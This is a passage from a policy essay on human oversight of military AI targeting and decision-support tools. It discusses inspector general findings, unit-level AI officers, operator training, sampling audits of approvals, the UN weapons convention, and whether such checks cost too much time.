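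Even the inspectors had trouble getting access to what they were supposed to check. Policy officials refused to let them observe a steering committee meeting or open the tool that tracked progress. The tool relied on organisations reporting their own work, and one official admitted that its data were incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff said it had verified the reports from the commands, but the inspectors could not confirm this.

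Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, partly agreed with the recommendations but rejected the need for a plan to comply with the law. He said the department already complied because it had named a responsible official and the center still had full-time staff. The inspectors disagreed and left both recommendations open. They wrote that the department "may not comply" with the policy and that it lacked some of the people and tools needed to comply fully. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* puts this more strongly, saying they found that the Pentagon is violating its policy and federal law.

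Turning the AI tenets memo into a binding rule would give Congress and the courts something to enforce, but it would do little for operators unless someone also paid for the staff to carry it out. Federal law already required the civilian harm policy and the center, but that did not prevent the loss of staff.

### A responsible-AI officer in each unit

CSET proposes that each unit have an officer to deal with AI, which would put help much closer to the operator. The officer would pass on new information about a system, teach people about it and report its failures to a higher authority. CSET compares the role to the safety programmes the services already run for accidents.

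An enlisted operator would have someone to report software errors to. For example, a drone analyst who notices that the software keeps labelling greenhouses as barracks could tell such an officer, and the observation would go into a record that other units and the developer can read. Otherwise, the analyst might correct the label, mention it to a colleague and move on, as happened with the remark about the school in Minab. Pooling records matters because the worst errors are often rare. If a system makes a certain mistake once in 500 outputs, a unit that sees 100 outputs a month will encounter it about once every five months and may take it for bad luck. Twenty such units would together report it about four times a month.

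The officer may hesitate to report that a commander's favourite tool is unreliable if that commander writes the officer's evaluation. Reports should therefore go to the testing office and the commander at the same time, and operators should be able to file them directly. The records must also connect to the databases that planners use. In a separate report, GAO recommended that the Pentagon and three other agencies require officials to collect lessons from buying AI, and all four agreed. Those lessons would help the people who write contracts, but an operator would not learn about the greenhouses from this requirement alone.

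### Training under the 2023 Political Declaration

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of other states have endorsed, is broader than Directive 3000.09 and expressly includes decision-support systems. States that endorse it say they should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. They also say their defence personnel should be able to audit how developers built the systems. The declaration is not legally binding, so soldiers cannot use it to demand training.

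Good training would teach operators which mistakes a system tends to make and when to stop relying on it. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that troops need to recognise when they should not hand a decision to a machine. In October 2026 he still called "appropriate levels of human judgment" the department's own term, and argued that exercising such judgment requires knowing a system's operating limits from development, testing and training. That seems right, so training depends on test results. A course without them can teach only general caution, which may lead soldiers to reject accurate warnings along with false ones.

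The military already has useful training to build on. The inspector general reports that the Joint Special Operations Command wrote its own training on cognitive bias and made it part of mission rehearsals, and that the civilian protection center had begun teaching a basic course. The Intercept (2026) reports that 212 people completed the center's basic training before the cuts. That is enough people to place some in a few headquarters, but too few to reach gun crews.

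The Pentagon has to know who is in its AI workforce before it can train them. GAO had already asked the department to set a timeline for defining that workforce. According to GAO, the department planned to assign codes to the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish, and it had sent GAO no further information as of September 2025. A private who corrects a model's labels every day might not be counted, because AI isn't in the job title.

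### Auditing the approvals

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An audit could test this in a particular headquarters. If the software records how long each approver looked at a target and whether they opened the sources, an outside team could check a random sample against the rules every month.

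The sample can be small. If officers skip the required check in 5% of approvals, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such case. The auditors would then have to ask the officer why the check was skipped, since there may have been a good reason. They would also have to check some targets against fresh evidence, because an officer can open every source and still be wrong.

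An audit would help an operator before firing, if officers check more carefully because someone may look, and afterward, if the record shows that the crew could not have known about an error, but not at the moment of firing. Crews should receive the results in some form. They would learn much more from "Inspectors found skipped checks in three of 60 approvals last month" than from a briefing that the system is trustworthy. West Point cadets followed an adviser more readily when they merely read that it had undergone extensive testing, so a reassuring statement can increase trust even without evidence to support it.

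### The UN weapons convention

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts was assigned to draft elements of a possible agreement, and the convention's seventh review conference, scheduled for November 2026, was due to consider the group's work. Members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text or weaken it.

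An agreement that required tests, training and a human able to intervene could help operators whose governments have no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. But the experts' subject is autonomous weapons, which do not include a gun that a crew fires at a target from a machine's list. Unless states widen that subject, even a strong, binding treaty would probably not cover the crew's software and would change little for the crew. The Political Declaration does cover the software, but it is not binding.

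### Whether checks cost too much time

The serious objection to these checks is that they slow an army down, and delay can also kill people. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, an article presenting NGC2 as ready to expand, an official argues that the biggest risk to national defence is "not moving fast enough". Suppose a new system would save one soldier's life a week by finding enemy artillery sooner. An eight-week review during a war would then result in eight more deaths, unless it found a flaw that would have killed more people. Reviewers should have to account for such deaths, but they rarely do.

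The strength of this objection depends on when the check takes place. The Army tested NGC2 in peacetime exercises and, by its own account, fixed most of the flaws within days or weeks, so the delay did little harm. Automatic logging, an audit the following month and a standard meaning for "high confidence" take none of an operator's time.

Permissions are more awkward, because a sergeant who takes over from a wounded lieutenant might be locked out of the tablet's fire-support application. Hospitals have the same problem with patient records, and many let a doctor override the lock in an emergency. The override is recorded automatically and reviewed afterwards. An army could do the same, as long as the override works without a network connection.

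Checks on the target itself take the most time. Looking at a recent image might take five minutes that a crew under mortar fire does not have, and commanders should be free to waive the check in that case. They have much less excuse to waive it when the target is a building and the attack is days away. Skipping the check may not save time overall, either. Officials from the Joint Staff and the combatant commands told the inspector general that misidentified targets waste munitions and take staff away from their usual duties to deal with the harm.
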